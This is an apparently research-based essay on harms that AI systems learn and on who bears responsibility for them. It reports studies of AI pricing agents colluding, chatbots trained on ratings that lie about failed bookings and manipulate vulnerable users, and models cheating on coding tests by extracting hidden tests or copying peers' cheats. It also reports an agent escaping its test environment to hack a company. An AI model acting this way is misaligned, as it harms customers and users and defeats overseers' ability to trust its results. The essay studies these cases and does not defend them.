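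Some of GPT-4's notes contained warnings against starting a price war. When the researchers replaced a copy's notes with such a warning, the copy set substantially higher prices. GPT-4 could have learned the idea from textbooks in its training text, but it applied the idea to this market during the task. The researchers later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

The people who deploy such models strongly influence the outcome, even if they never mention collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports prices 22% above the competitive level when two copies of a model were both instructed to value future profit. The figure was 10% when one of them pursued only immediate profit. With three sellers instructed to value future profit it was 36%, and with five it was 3%, so adding competitors did not steadily lower prices. Bichler and colleagues found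 that models kept prices high when they set a price every period from the full price history. Models that revised their pricing only occasionally, from a summary of their own profits, drifted towards competitive prices.

In Vending-Bench, a simulated business run by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026).

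### Chatbots trained on user ratings

The pricing programs made the profit their metric was meant to measure, at least within the simulation, but they harmed customers, whose losses nobody had included in the metric. In reward hacking, by contrast, a system raises the metric in a way that defeats the metric's purpose. For example, firms collect user ratings to learn whether a chatbot helped, but a chatbot can also earn good ratings by flattering or lying to users.

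Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on user ratings, with other language models playing the users and rating the answers from 1 to 10. They started from a version of Llama 3 that had already received safety training and behaved well in almost all of the researchers' tests. They trained it to write more answers like those in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and fewer like those in the lowest-rated sixteenth, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

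Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight or a table and the booking tool failed. Users gave low ratings when they were told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage people who wanted to go on drinking or stealing. It also learned to play down the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and to agree with political opinions, however extreme.

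Few real populations consist entirely of people who reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users open to this kind of manipulation. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave sensible advice to nearly everyone else. It could identify those users from background notes about each person.

An invented example shows why training can favour targeting such a small group. Suppose 98 of 100 users rate honest advice 8 and encouragement 3, while the other two rate honest advice 4 and encouragement 9. A chatbot that is honest with everyone averages 7.92, one that encourages everyone averages 3.12, and one that is honest with the 98 and encourages the other two averages 8.02. Manipulating two people raises the average by only a tenth of a point, but training still pushes towards it. A manager who watched the average rating would see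 a slight improvement.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data made little difference, even when they supplied up to 75% of it. Using a separate model to screen out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them often helped, and it stopped the lies about bookings. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the manipulative models.

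No real people took part, and the researchers designed the situations to reward harmful behaviour; the booking tool, for instance, always failed. We can therefore infer little from the study about how often a commercial chatbot would learn to manipulate people. But the results show that a model can learn a harmful strategy in training even if it starts out well behaved and very few users reward that strategy. OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

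### Models tuned to win customers, votes and attention

This can happen even when the audience is not unusually gullible. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people said which they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the message that most of them chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The metric was the audience's choice, a stand-in for what a shop, a campaign or an influencer would want.

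With the second version, the trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against the same models before this training. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for several kinds of harm, and people checked its judgements. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after the training.

| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
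| False or misleading sales claims | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of harmful acts in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

El and Zou's most quoted figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Disinformation fell in Llama's posts, but behaviour got worse in the other nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had been instructed to stay truthful. The individual falsehoods were often small. One pitch for a watch case added that it was made of silicone, which the product description had not mentioned. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, while the news report gave it as at least 78.

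It is less clear that the falsehoods won people over. Qwen's sales claims became less accurate even though it won barely more than half of its sales contests. Real people who compared product descriptions preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. That shows that training made the pitches more attractive to humans, but their tone may have improved while they also picked up a few more false details. If so, the deception was partly a by-product of training on the winning pitches, and it would be an overstatement to call it a strategy.

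### Cheating on tests

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found reward hacking when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The metric was the model's score for completing software tasks. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, though it gave no percentage.

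The cheating made METR's main measurement almost useless. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. Sol's estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

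Sol must have found these particular loopholes during the tasks, since METR did not train it. A general tendency to exploit loopholes could have come from its earlier training, but METR also thinks a task's wording affects how often a model cheats. METR's evaluation could not separate the effects of training and wording.

Vaid (2026) came closer to separating them in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* by keeping the model the same and changing what it could read. The models had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade code written to fool the test and required a model that could not finish the task to stop and explain why. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put copies of it in teams whose members could read one another's earlier code. Of the copies that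 saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

One sentence in the instructions explained much of the first cheating in these teams. It correctly stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, which is an ordinary thing for a manager to write. Models working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members who had neither the sentence nor any earlier work to look at cheated in 4 of 68.

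Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop other models from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 models that then saw the cheat also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as a kind of permission, but that any cheat, accepted or not, also shows other models how to get past the faulty test.

The habit lasted as long as the conversation did. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of the copies that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh copy took over with only the first copy's written notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Nothing in the stored numbers had changed, so there was no lasting lesson to pass on. Training still mattered, however. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. (Vaid planted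 the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all of them involved programming, so they don't show how often this would start in an ordinary workplace.)

### What people could have foreseen

Reward hacking was a known type of failure long before these models existed. To define it, Vaid cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, and a more formal treatment from 2022. When METR tested Sol, it already had a standard method for dealing with cheating. Williams and colleagues could cite papers from 2022 and 2023 on chatbots that tell users what they want to hear.

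*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces the worry about pricing programs to about 2015. By 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission had discussed it at a hearing, and the Canadian and British competition authorities had published papers on it. Calvano's experiment came two years later. The German petrol stations adopted their software after the worry arose but before the experiment. At that time a competition lawyer would probably have heard of the problem, but the owner of a single station might well not have.

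The particular behaviour was much harder to predict. Williams and colleagues expected screening the training data to work better than it did, and nobody had told the chatbot to bring up the weather in New York. Calvano's team wrote the update rule but did not program the pattern of retaliation and recovery. Vaid correctly predicted, in a preregistration, that an "accepted" label would increase copying, but most models also copied a cheat labelled "rejected".

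These cases probably make failures look more predictable than they are. Researchers design experiments around problems they already suspect, so they are unlikely to have tested for a type of failure that nobody has thought of. "Reward hacking" is also a very broad type. Someone who knows only that a system may raise its metric in the wrong way has reason to be careful but does not know which behaviour to look for.

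Narrower warnings are more useful, and several now exist. A firm that trains a chatbot on user ratings in 2026 can expect it to become more flattering and perhaps to lie about failed tasks. The harm is then foreseeable in kind, meaning that the firm can expect this type of harm even though it can't know which users the chatbot will mislead or what it will tell them. Someone who releases a computer worm today is in much the same position. The firm therefore has good reason to check more than the average rating.

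## Accountability for tools, and what learning changes

Under tool-based accountability, the people who made, chose or used a tool are responsible for the harm it does, rather than the tool itself. Ladder manufacturers, for example, know that some of their customers will fall. When someone does, we ask whether the maker built the ladder badly, whether the owner bought the wrong one for the job, and whether the climber was careless. The same rule might apply equally well to a chatbot that learns to flatter its users, unless learning changes something the rule depends on.

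### A knife, a brake and an autopilot

Responsibility for harm involving a tool usually depends on whether someone misused the tool, whether it was defective, and whether anyone failed in a duty of care. If a cook stabs a colleague with a knife that isn't defective, the cook is responsible and the maker isn't. If the blade flies out of its handle while the cook is chopping onions, the knife was defective and the maker is responsible. If the cook leaves the knife on a low table and a toddler picks it up, nobody misused it and it wasn't defective, but the cook should have taken more care.

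When a van's brake fails because of a bad casting, the manufacturer is accountable. The driver may also be accountable if the brake had been grinding for a month, and so may a mechanic who passed it without inspecting it.

An autopilot can fly a plane for hours with nobody touching the controls, but people are still responsible for what it does. If the pilots enter the wrong altitude, they are responsible for the result. If a faulty sensor gives the autopilot wrong readings, the manufacturer or the maintenance firm is responsible. If the autopilot hands back control as designed and the pilots don't notice, they have failed in their duty to watch it. A machine can therefore act on its own without making it hard to assign responsibility, as long as people know what it will do.

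Andreas Matthias explained in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a maker supplies a manual describing a machine's normal use, control of the machine passes to the operator, along with responsibility for that use. The manual can be unwritten. Everyone knows how candles work, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible because candles don't explode in normal use. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth is steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole, society bears the loss.

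The rule also applies easily to some uses of AI. Lawyers have filed court documents that cited cases a chatbot had made up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) treats the chatbot as a tool and the lawyer who signs the document as responsible for its contents.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias described the rule in order to argue that learning machines break it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

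1. People answer for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns as it works cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
3. So they do not answer for what it learns to do.
4. The machine cannot answer for it either.
5. So there are harms for which someone should answer although nobody meets the conditions for answering. This is a responsibility gap.

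One of Matthias's examples is close to the learned harms at issue here. Sony's robot dog, AIBO, could learn new ways of walking, and he imagines a later version that adjusts its gait to improve its overall performance. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the flat and injures a child. Nobody programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

To support premise 2, Matthias describes how programmers gradually lost control of their products. They used to write every line, so any error was theirs and they could find it. They cannot read a neural network line by line, so they can only test what it does. A system that keeps learning after release also keeps changing, so earlier tests may no longer apply. Because exploration involves mistakes, Matthias calls errors a feature of such systems, though they would be flaws in an ordinary machine.

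He hardly argues for premise 4. He attributes the errors to the machine, but his concern is the injustice of blaming people for them. Königs (2022) points out in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that writers on the subject usually assume the machines are not enough like agents to be responsible. This is safe to assume of a robot dog. If it were false of some more capable system, there might be no responsibility gap, because the system itself could be responsible for the harm.

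Matthias thought society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap. His critics mostly dispute premises 1 and 2.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Premise 2 is true if "predict" means predicting each action, but people rarely need to do that to be responsible. A driver who texts at the wheel doesn't know what he will hit, but he is to blame because a crash is a foreseeable result of texting while driving. Similarly, the makers of a robot dog could not have predicted the gallop, but they could have foreseen the kind of harm involved, since a robot running around a flat might knock over a child.

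Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, illustrates this with a die that does some damage whenever it shows the same number five times in a row. The chance of that in five rolls is 1 in 1,296. (Hilbert's figure of 0.01% is the chance for one particular number.) If a million customers each roll the die five times, the maker can't predict which of them will get a streak, but can expect about 770 streaks, give or take a few dozen. The maker chose to sell a die with those odds and is responsible for that choice, even though chance determined who got hurt. A clear warning might move some of the responsibility to the customers.

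Large numbers of users make rare events predictable in the same way. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Hilbert calculates that this amounts to 630,000 of its 900 million weekly users. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot harmed any of them, but a company that expects so many vulnerable users can't treat the first one who comes to harm as a surprise.

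Matthias anticipated something like this in a footnote. Even if we know that 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, he writes, that doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help with responsibility. This seems wrong, because drug companies can't guarantee that a medicine will suit every patient, but people still expect them to know its side effects and warn about them. *Operational Agency* (2026) draws this comparison and argues that developers cannot plead ignorance of a risk recorded in their own system's logs.

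The comparison with dice is imperfect because anyone can work out the odds for a die before selling it, whereas the developers of a learning system have to estimate them from tests, and further learning may change them. Sometimes, though, developers can foresee a problem from the metric itself. Hilbert mentions an algorithm that American health providers used to decide which patients should get extra care. Its designers used past medical costs as a stand-in for need, and as a result Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. The designers could have seen before training that someone who has had little treatment will have low past costs, however ill they are.

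A more serious problem is how broadly to define a "kind" of harm. If "something might go wrong" counts, every harm is foreseeable and nobody has an excuse. Hilbert insists that even surprising behaviour "did originate somewhere" in human decisions, but that establishes only causal responsibility. A better test is whether the maker could have worked out a precaution from the description. "A robot that runs may hit a child" passes because the maker could limit the robot's speed, but a general warning about reward hacking fails because it doesn't point to any particular precaution.

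### Choosing to release the system

Another objection is that premise 1 doesn't say when a person must have had control and knowledge. Hart's drunken sea captain may have been too drunk to steer when the ship sank. He was still responsible, because he had been sober when he started drinking. Similarly, someone who releases a system they can't predict usually knows that they can't.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, apply this to a manager at a car company who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They think people may fairly blame the manager for a crash. They are less sure about the developers, who often have little say in whether a product goes on sale. Königs imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures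 bystanders. The engineer could not control the vehicle by then, but the injuries still resulted from her negligence.

Matthias partly concedes this. In another footnote he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without warning of the dangers, but adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He also describes a program that checks for lung cancer where there is no experienced pathologist. It sometimes diagnoses cancer in healthy people because its designers made it err on the side of caution. Matthias suggests that society as a whole has accepted that risk, since the alternative is no diagnosis.

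That reply is fair for the cancer program, but it doesn't apply to every product. Facebook could have shown posts in order of date, and a firm can run a chatbot without training it on user ratings. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, builds this difference into her account. She compares using such a system to delegating a task, and traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate, both those who designed and approved the system and those who used it. To avoid blame, they needed to have been careful and to have had a purpose good enough to justify exposing others to the risk. Saving battery power or getting more clicks would justify much less risk than finding cancer would.

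### Setting limits and watching results

People can also control a system without predicting it. In one of Matthias's examples, a learning lift leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and a company loses money because of the missed meeting. Matthias argues that the manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic. But the manufacturer could have added a fixed rule that any call older than three minutes gets the next free lift. The system could still learn anything about traffic, and nobody would wait half an hour unless the lifts were full or broken.

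Developers can also remove limits, and that choice is plainly theirs. Hilbert describes a test of an AI agent's hacking ability in which the operators had switched off some of its safety controls. The agent escaped its test environment and broke into an unrelated company's systems, apparently to get a better score. The intrusion lasted four and a half days and involved about 17,600 recorded actions. Nobody had told the agent to attack that company, but the operators had given a hacking system a score to raise and removed some of the controls that might have stopped it.

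Many systems today are easier to control than the ones Matthias had in mind, because their parameters stay fixed after training. Developers can at least test the version they release. Such testing helps less with behavior a language model picks up during a task, such as copying a teammate's cheat.

Matthias doubts that people can supervise machines that are too fast for them or have better information. Nobody can check the decisions of sixteen lifts in real time, but a building manager can read a weekly list of the longest waits and change the rules. The difficulty is knowing what to put on the list. When Williams and colleagues screened out their chatbot's lies about bookings, it learned a different trick instead. Limits and monitoring give people a good deal of control over the harms they have thought of.

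Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to aim for "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. First, the people and machines together must respond to the reasons that matter to the humans concerned, such as the safety of pedestrians. Second, at least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand what it can and cannot do, and know that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Neither condition requires anyone to predict each action or operate the system directly, but many real systems won't meet them.

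### The careful maker

A maker might do all of this and still fail to foresee a harm. Porter gives the example of a care home with robots that adapt to each resident's preferences when helping them stand up. The makers developed the robots with physical therapists and specialists in ageing. One day a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

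Although nobody could have predicted that combination, pulling too hard is an obvious risk in a lifting robot, and a fixed limit on force might have protected Tom whatever the robot had learned. This makes the case a weaker example of unforeseeable harm than it first appears.

Pricing software may provide a better example. Imagine a developer in 2005 who sells petrol stations a program that learns to raise profit. She checks it for bugs, makes sure that it cannot exchange messages with competitors, and monitors its results. Profits go up, as she would expect if the program were working properly. But the programs have learned to retaliate against price cuts, as Calvano's did, and drivers are paying too much. People only began to worry about such programs about ten years later, so it is hard to say what she neglected. A developer who sold the same program today would not have that excuse.

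Königs accepts that a gap could exist only in cases like hers, where nobody was careless or malicious. But he questions whether the machine's autonomy changes anything in these cases, since nobody is to blame either when a careful maker's ordinary machine causes an unforeseeable accident. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, make a similar comparison with bridges, which sometimes fall down although everyone took reasonable precautions. People accept this without talking of a gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers and courts know what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, but that this is disputed for learning systems. They add that leaving the question to engineers would let them set the standard for judging their own conduct.

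Unlike the bridge, the program also keeps trying different behaviours as it learns. If it settles on a harmful pattern, that pattern is most likely one its makers failed to rule out, because they will have blocked or penalised the ones they knew about. So learning may not give makers a new excuse, but it probably lets them truthfully use an old one, "we could not have known", more often.

Blame may also fall on people who were not at fault. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. This can happen even when the kind of harm was foreseeable, because the person nearest to the accident may not be the one who could have foreseen it.

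### Four gaps, and which of them learning causes

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, whereas Matthias writes as if there were only one. They use "accountability" for the duty to explain oneself, which is closer to what earlier sections called answerability.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What learning adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame | A crash that no one person could have predicted or prevented | Unpredictable behaviour, which gives people a genuine excuse |
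| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who can't explain a diagnosis made with software | A system whose workings even its designers can't read |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to citizens | A private contractor that can't or won't say why its software got welfare payments wrong | Some of the same obscurity, on top of outsourcing and data from many sources |
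| Active responsibility | People who know that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | A manager who thinks that users' well-being is not her job | Very little |

Learning contributes most directly to the culpability gap, the one Matthias described. It is not the only cause of that gap, since the problem of many hands is much older than machine learning. Learning also makes decisions harder for people to explain, but a company can create the same difficulty by keeping its software secret, even if the software involves no machine learning.

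The gap in active responsibility comes from staff training, workplace culture and pressure from above. Much of what went wrong at Facebook over Myanmar is an example of this gap. The company had plenty of warnings but lacked people with both the authority and the will to act on them, a problem that even a perfectly predictable algorithm would not have solved.

Better technical explanations would therefore help with only part of the problem. An explanation may also come too late, since working out afterwards why a car crashed doesn't mean anyone could have foreseen the crash.

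### Kiener: many people are answerable

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener takes almost the opposite view from Matthias in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). He thinks that when AI does harm, there are usually too many responsible people, not too few. His argument depends on what he calls strict moral answerability. A person is morally answerable for a harm if

- they caused it or contributed to it, and
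- they had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

"Strict" means that the person need not have done anything wrong. Kiener's model case is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who hits a child through no fault of his own. Every driver has an obligation to guard against hitting people. According to Kiener, the driver owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have stopped in time.

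To explain why the driver would owe the parents this, Kiener starts from an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you had a reason to take your children to the beach and didn't manage it, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver had a reason to keep the child safe. He no longer can, so Kiener asks what the next best thing would be. Shrugging and calling it bad luck would insult the parents and add a second injury to the first. To avoid this, the driver has to acknowledge his part, explain what happened and assure them that he took their child's safety seriously. Kiener concludes that the parents are entitled to demand this, and that being open to such a demand is a form of responsibility. He presents this as the best explanation of such cases, but admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

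He then applies the two conditions to AI. Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear. Dan, who owns the car, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One day the sensors register a brief gap in the fog as a clear road, and the car speeds up, loses its grip and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable because they each contributed to the crash and had an obligation to guard against crashes. The same may be true of the testers, regulators, safety consultants and executives. Someone who contributed less may have a weaker duty to answer, but still has one.

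Victims can't realistically demand answers from everyone involved, but picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unfair. Kiener suggests that some of those people could voluntarily take responsibility, which would give others permission to hold them to account without injustice.

Some philosophers will deny that this is responsibility. Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for what reflects their judgement. The accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement, and Shoemaker says explicitly that the driver is not answerable for it. Kiener's argument shows that the driver should speak to the parents, but it is less clear that he has anything to justify. He might owe them kindness and information for reasons unrelated to responsibility for the death.

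Matthias could accept most of Kiener's argument and still hold that the culpability gap remains. Under that argument, the careful developer of 2005 would owe drivers an explanation but would not deserve blame. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for what they did, blame may be unnecessary unless their answers reveal a fault. That depends on whether victims are satisfied with a sincere answer from someone who did nothing wrong, and many may not be.

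A learning system can contribute to a harm, so it can meet Kiener's first condition. It meets the second only if it can have obligations, and his paper gives no reason to think it can.

### Whether there is a gap, and who gains from one

Other philosophers doubt that there is a problem to solve. Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may exist, but argues that nobody has said clearly when they occur and that they would not be very worrying anyway. He points out that a person can have a moral duty to compensate a victim without deserving blame, so the victim may still be owed compensation when nobody is to blame. Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020). He rejects both the pessimists who want to ban these systems and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, because both assume that technology has opened one. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility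 Gaps* (2022), accepts that there are gaps but thinks some are welcome.

These views are persuasive in the ordinary case, where somebody was careless or should have known better. They are less persuasive when the maker was careful, if learning makes unforeseen harm more common. One bridge collapse that is nobody's fault is bad luck, but if an industry produced such accidents every month, people would reasonably ask whether it should be allowed to continue.

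The philosopher Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns against the opposite error of treating the machine as the culprit. He argues that AI is a tool built by people with clear interests, often corporate ones, and that the more we humanise it, the more easily its creators can avoid responsibility. For example, a spokesman can say "the algorithm decided" without saying who approved the algorithm.

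That is a good reason to be careful about how we talk, but it doesn't show that a system could never be responsible, because a claim that is convenient for companies may still be true. Blaming a system also wouldn't automatically excuse anyone, since two people can both be fully to blame for the same thing. Harari blames Facebook's executives as well as its algorithms. Companies can also abuse the gap argument by saying that nobody could have known. Matthias doesn't seem to want them to use it that way. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule".

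### When the tool model would fail

Tool-based accountability would leave nobody to answer for a harm only if a system learned a type of harm that its makers, managers and users could not reasonably have foreseen, they had a good enough reason to release the system, and sensible limits and monitoring missed the harm. Such cases are possible, but they are rarer than Matthias suggests, and they end once people learn of the danger. They also don't support blaming the system, because the fact that no person is responsible doesn't make the system responsible.

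The rule could also fail by leaving out the system itself, if the system is responsible. Hilbert thinks a machine could be responsible only if it replaced its own goals with new ones that didn't come from any human input, and he says no such machine exists. Reward hacking doesn't meet this condition, because the system is still pursuing the goal people gave it.

This condition seems to be the wrong one. A program that replaced its goal with a random one would break the chain of human intentions, but that wouldn't make the program someone we could blame. People can be blamed even though they don't invent their goals from nothing. Hilbert compares developers to the parents of a 15-year-old learning to drive, who answer for much of what the child does at the wheel. By the time the child is 30, the parents no longer answer for the driving, although their influence remains. The difference is that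 the adult can understand why dangerous driving is wrong and slow down for that reason.

A learning system would have to be like the adult in those respects. It would have to decide on the harmful course itself, and be able to recognise reasons against causing harm and act on them even when the metric favoured the harmful course. There would also have to be some point in blaming it. Porter thinks that no system met the conditions for moral agency when she wrote in 2021, but that a future one could, and might then share responsibility with the people who delegated the task to it. Learning by trial and error is not enough, since the simple feed with two kinds of post did that without representing any reasons.

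## Whether the system decides or only its makers do

Harari's claim that Facebook's algorithms "decided" to promote outrage is false if a ranking system can't act. A river that floods a village causes harm without acting, but a dog that steals a sausage acts, if only in a modest way, because it smells the sausage, wants it and jumps for it.

The philosopher Christian List has proposed a test for agency that the dog would pass. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, adopt it and assume that many existing AI systems pass it too. An entity has minimal agency if it has

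- states that represent how things are,
- states that set goals, and
- the ability to act in pursuit of those goals, guided by what it represents.

### What a ranker could want

The simple feed with two kinds of post has representations of a sort. Its estimates, 4% for calm posts and 6% for outraged ones, stand for how viewers respond, and they can be wrong. The feed also acts on its surroundings by filling people's screens. A goal is harder to find. The feed has a rule for picking the higher estimate, but no stored number represents engagement as good. Whether following that rule amounts to wanting engagement depends on what wanting is.

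Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, go through four theories of desire and argue that an AI system could have desires on the first three at least. Applied to the feed, the theories give roughly these answers:

| Theory | What a desire for engagement would be | Does the feed have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | A tendency to do whatever one believes will bring engagement | Yes, if its estimates count as beliefs |
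| Teleofunctionalist | A state whose function, which may come from evolution, learning or design, is to cause such behaviour | Probably |
| Reward theory | A learning system that strengthens what it just did when it registers engagement | Yes, while it is still learning |
| Phenomenological | A tendency to feel pleasure at engagement | Very unlikely |

The reward theory fits learning by trial and error well, but if it were the whole truth, a language model would lose its desires when its developers stopped training it, although it would go on behaving exactly as before. The functionalist theory avoids this problem but makes desires very easy to have. Altehenger and colleagues accept that, and say such systems have minds only "in a minimal sense", without feelings or self-awareness.

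*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) offers a stricter criterion. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system is an agent if people can predict and explain it well by treating it as one. The simple feed does badly by this criterion, because two numbers and a short formula already predict everything it will do, and saying that it "wants" engagement adds nothing. A language model working on a programming task does better. When GPT-5.6 Luna met a problem with a faulty test, nobody could have predicted its next move from its billions of internal numbers. But someone who saw that the test was wrong and assumed the model was trying to pass the tests would have had a fair idea of what to look for.

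On this test, the feed is a borderline case at best, a language-model agent is a much better candidate, and Facebook's ranker was somewhere in between. But Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that existing language models and reinforcement learners have no mental states, whether we judge by what goes on inside them or by how useful it is to describe them as having such states. If so, their behavior is never intentional.

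List's own question is about free will, for which he adds two conditions to agency. The agent must have alternatives, and its beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does. The feed seems to meet both of these. It could have shown calm posts, and would have done so if its estimates had been the other way round. Nearly all the difficulty is therefore in deciding whether the feed has beliefs and goals in the first place. (List leaves open whether any current system has free will.)

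### Floridi and Sanders, and Johnson's reply

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders claimed that a moral agent is something "not necessarily exhibiting free will or mental states", as quoted by List. On their view, an artificial agent can be a source of moral harm if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without a prompt from outside, and can adapt the rules by which it does so. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (2018) points out that their definition covers software whose designer fixes the goal while machine learning supplies the behaviour, and the feed fits that description.

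The proposal lets investigators identify a program as the source of a harm, and change it or switch it off, even when the harm came from a network of people and programs in which no person did anything wrong. But Floridi and Sanders distinguished being the source of a harm from being responsible for it in the full sense, which they agreed requires more. Someone who accepts their view can call Facebook's ranking a source of evil in Myanmar without having to conclude that it deserves blame.

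The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing also covers the philosopher Deborah Johnson's reply that computer systems matter morally but are not moral agents, because their purposes come from the people who design and use them. A landmine, for example, can explode years after the soldiers who laid it went home, but the purpose of killing whoever steps on it came from them and, before that, from the manufacturer.

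This works less neatly for a harmful pattern that nobody had in mind. Facebook's managers wanted engagement, not outrage. Johnson's side can answer that the pattern still served the managers' goal. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) argues similarly that a system's apparent goals derive from "programmed or trained objectives" and that responsibility lies with those who design and delegate. In *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) held that a designer keeps strong moral responsibility even if the agent can rewrite every rule controlling it.

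All of that may be right about the designers, but the system could still be responsible too, since responsibility can have more than one bearer. To rule that out, Johnson needs the further claim that purposes taken from other people can't make something an agent. That seems too strong. A delivery driver gets the purpose of delivering parcels from her employer, and she is still an agent. But unlike the feed, which has only the purpose it was given, she also has purposes of her own, such as paying the rent and not killing anyone, and can weigh them against her employer's.

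### Keshet: a random draw is not a choice

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues against the idea that language models choose what they write. A model produces text one piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities.

Keshet writes that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". Suppose a coding model meets a faulty test and gives a 70% probability to a word that begins an honest report and 30% to a word that begins a cheat. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.7, the model reports the fault, and otherwise it cheats. In ten runs, it will cheat about three times. The model is the same in every run, and only the random numbers differ.

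People can also change the probabilities without changing the model. A setting called temperature, T, replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 84% and 16%. Whoever lowered the temperature has nearly halved the chance of cheating.

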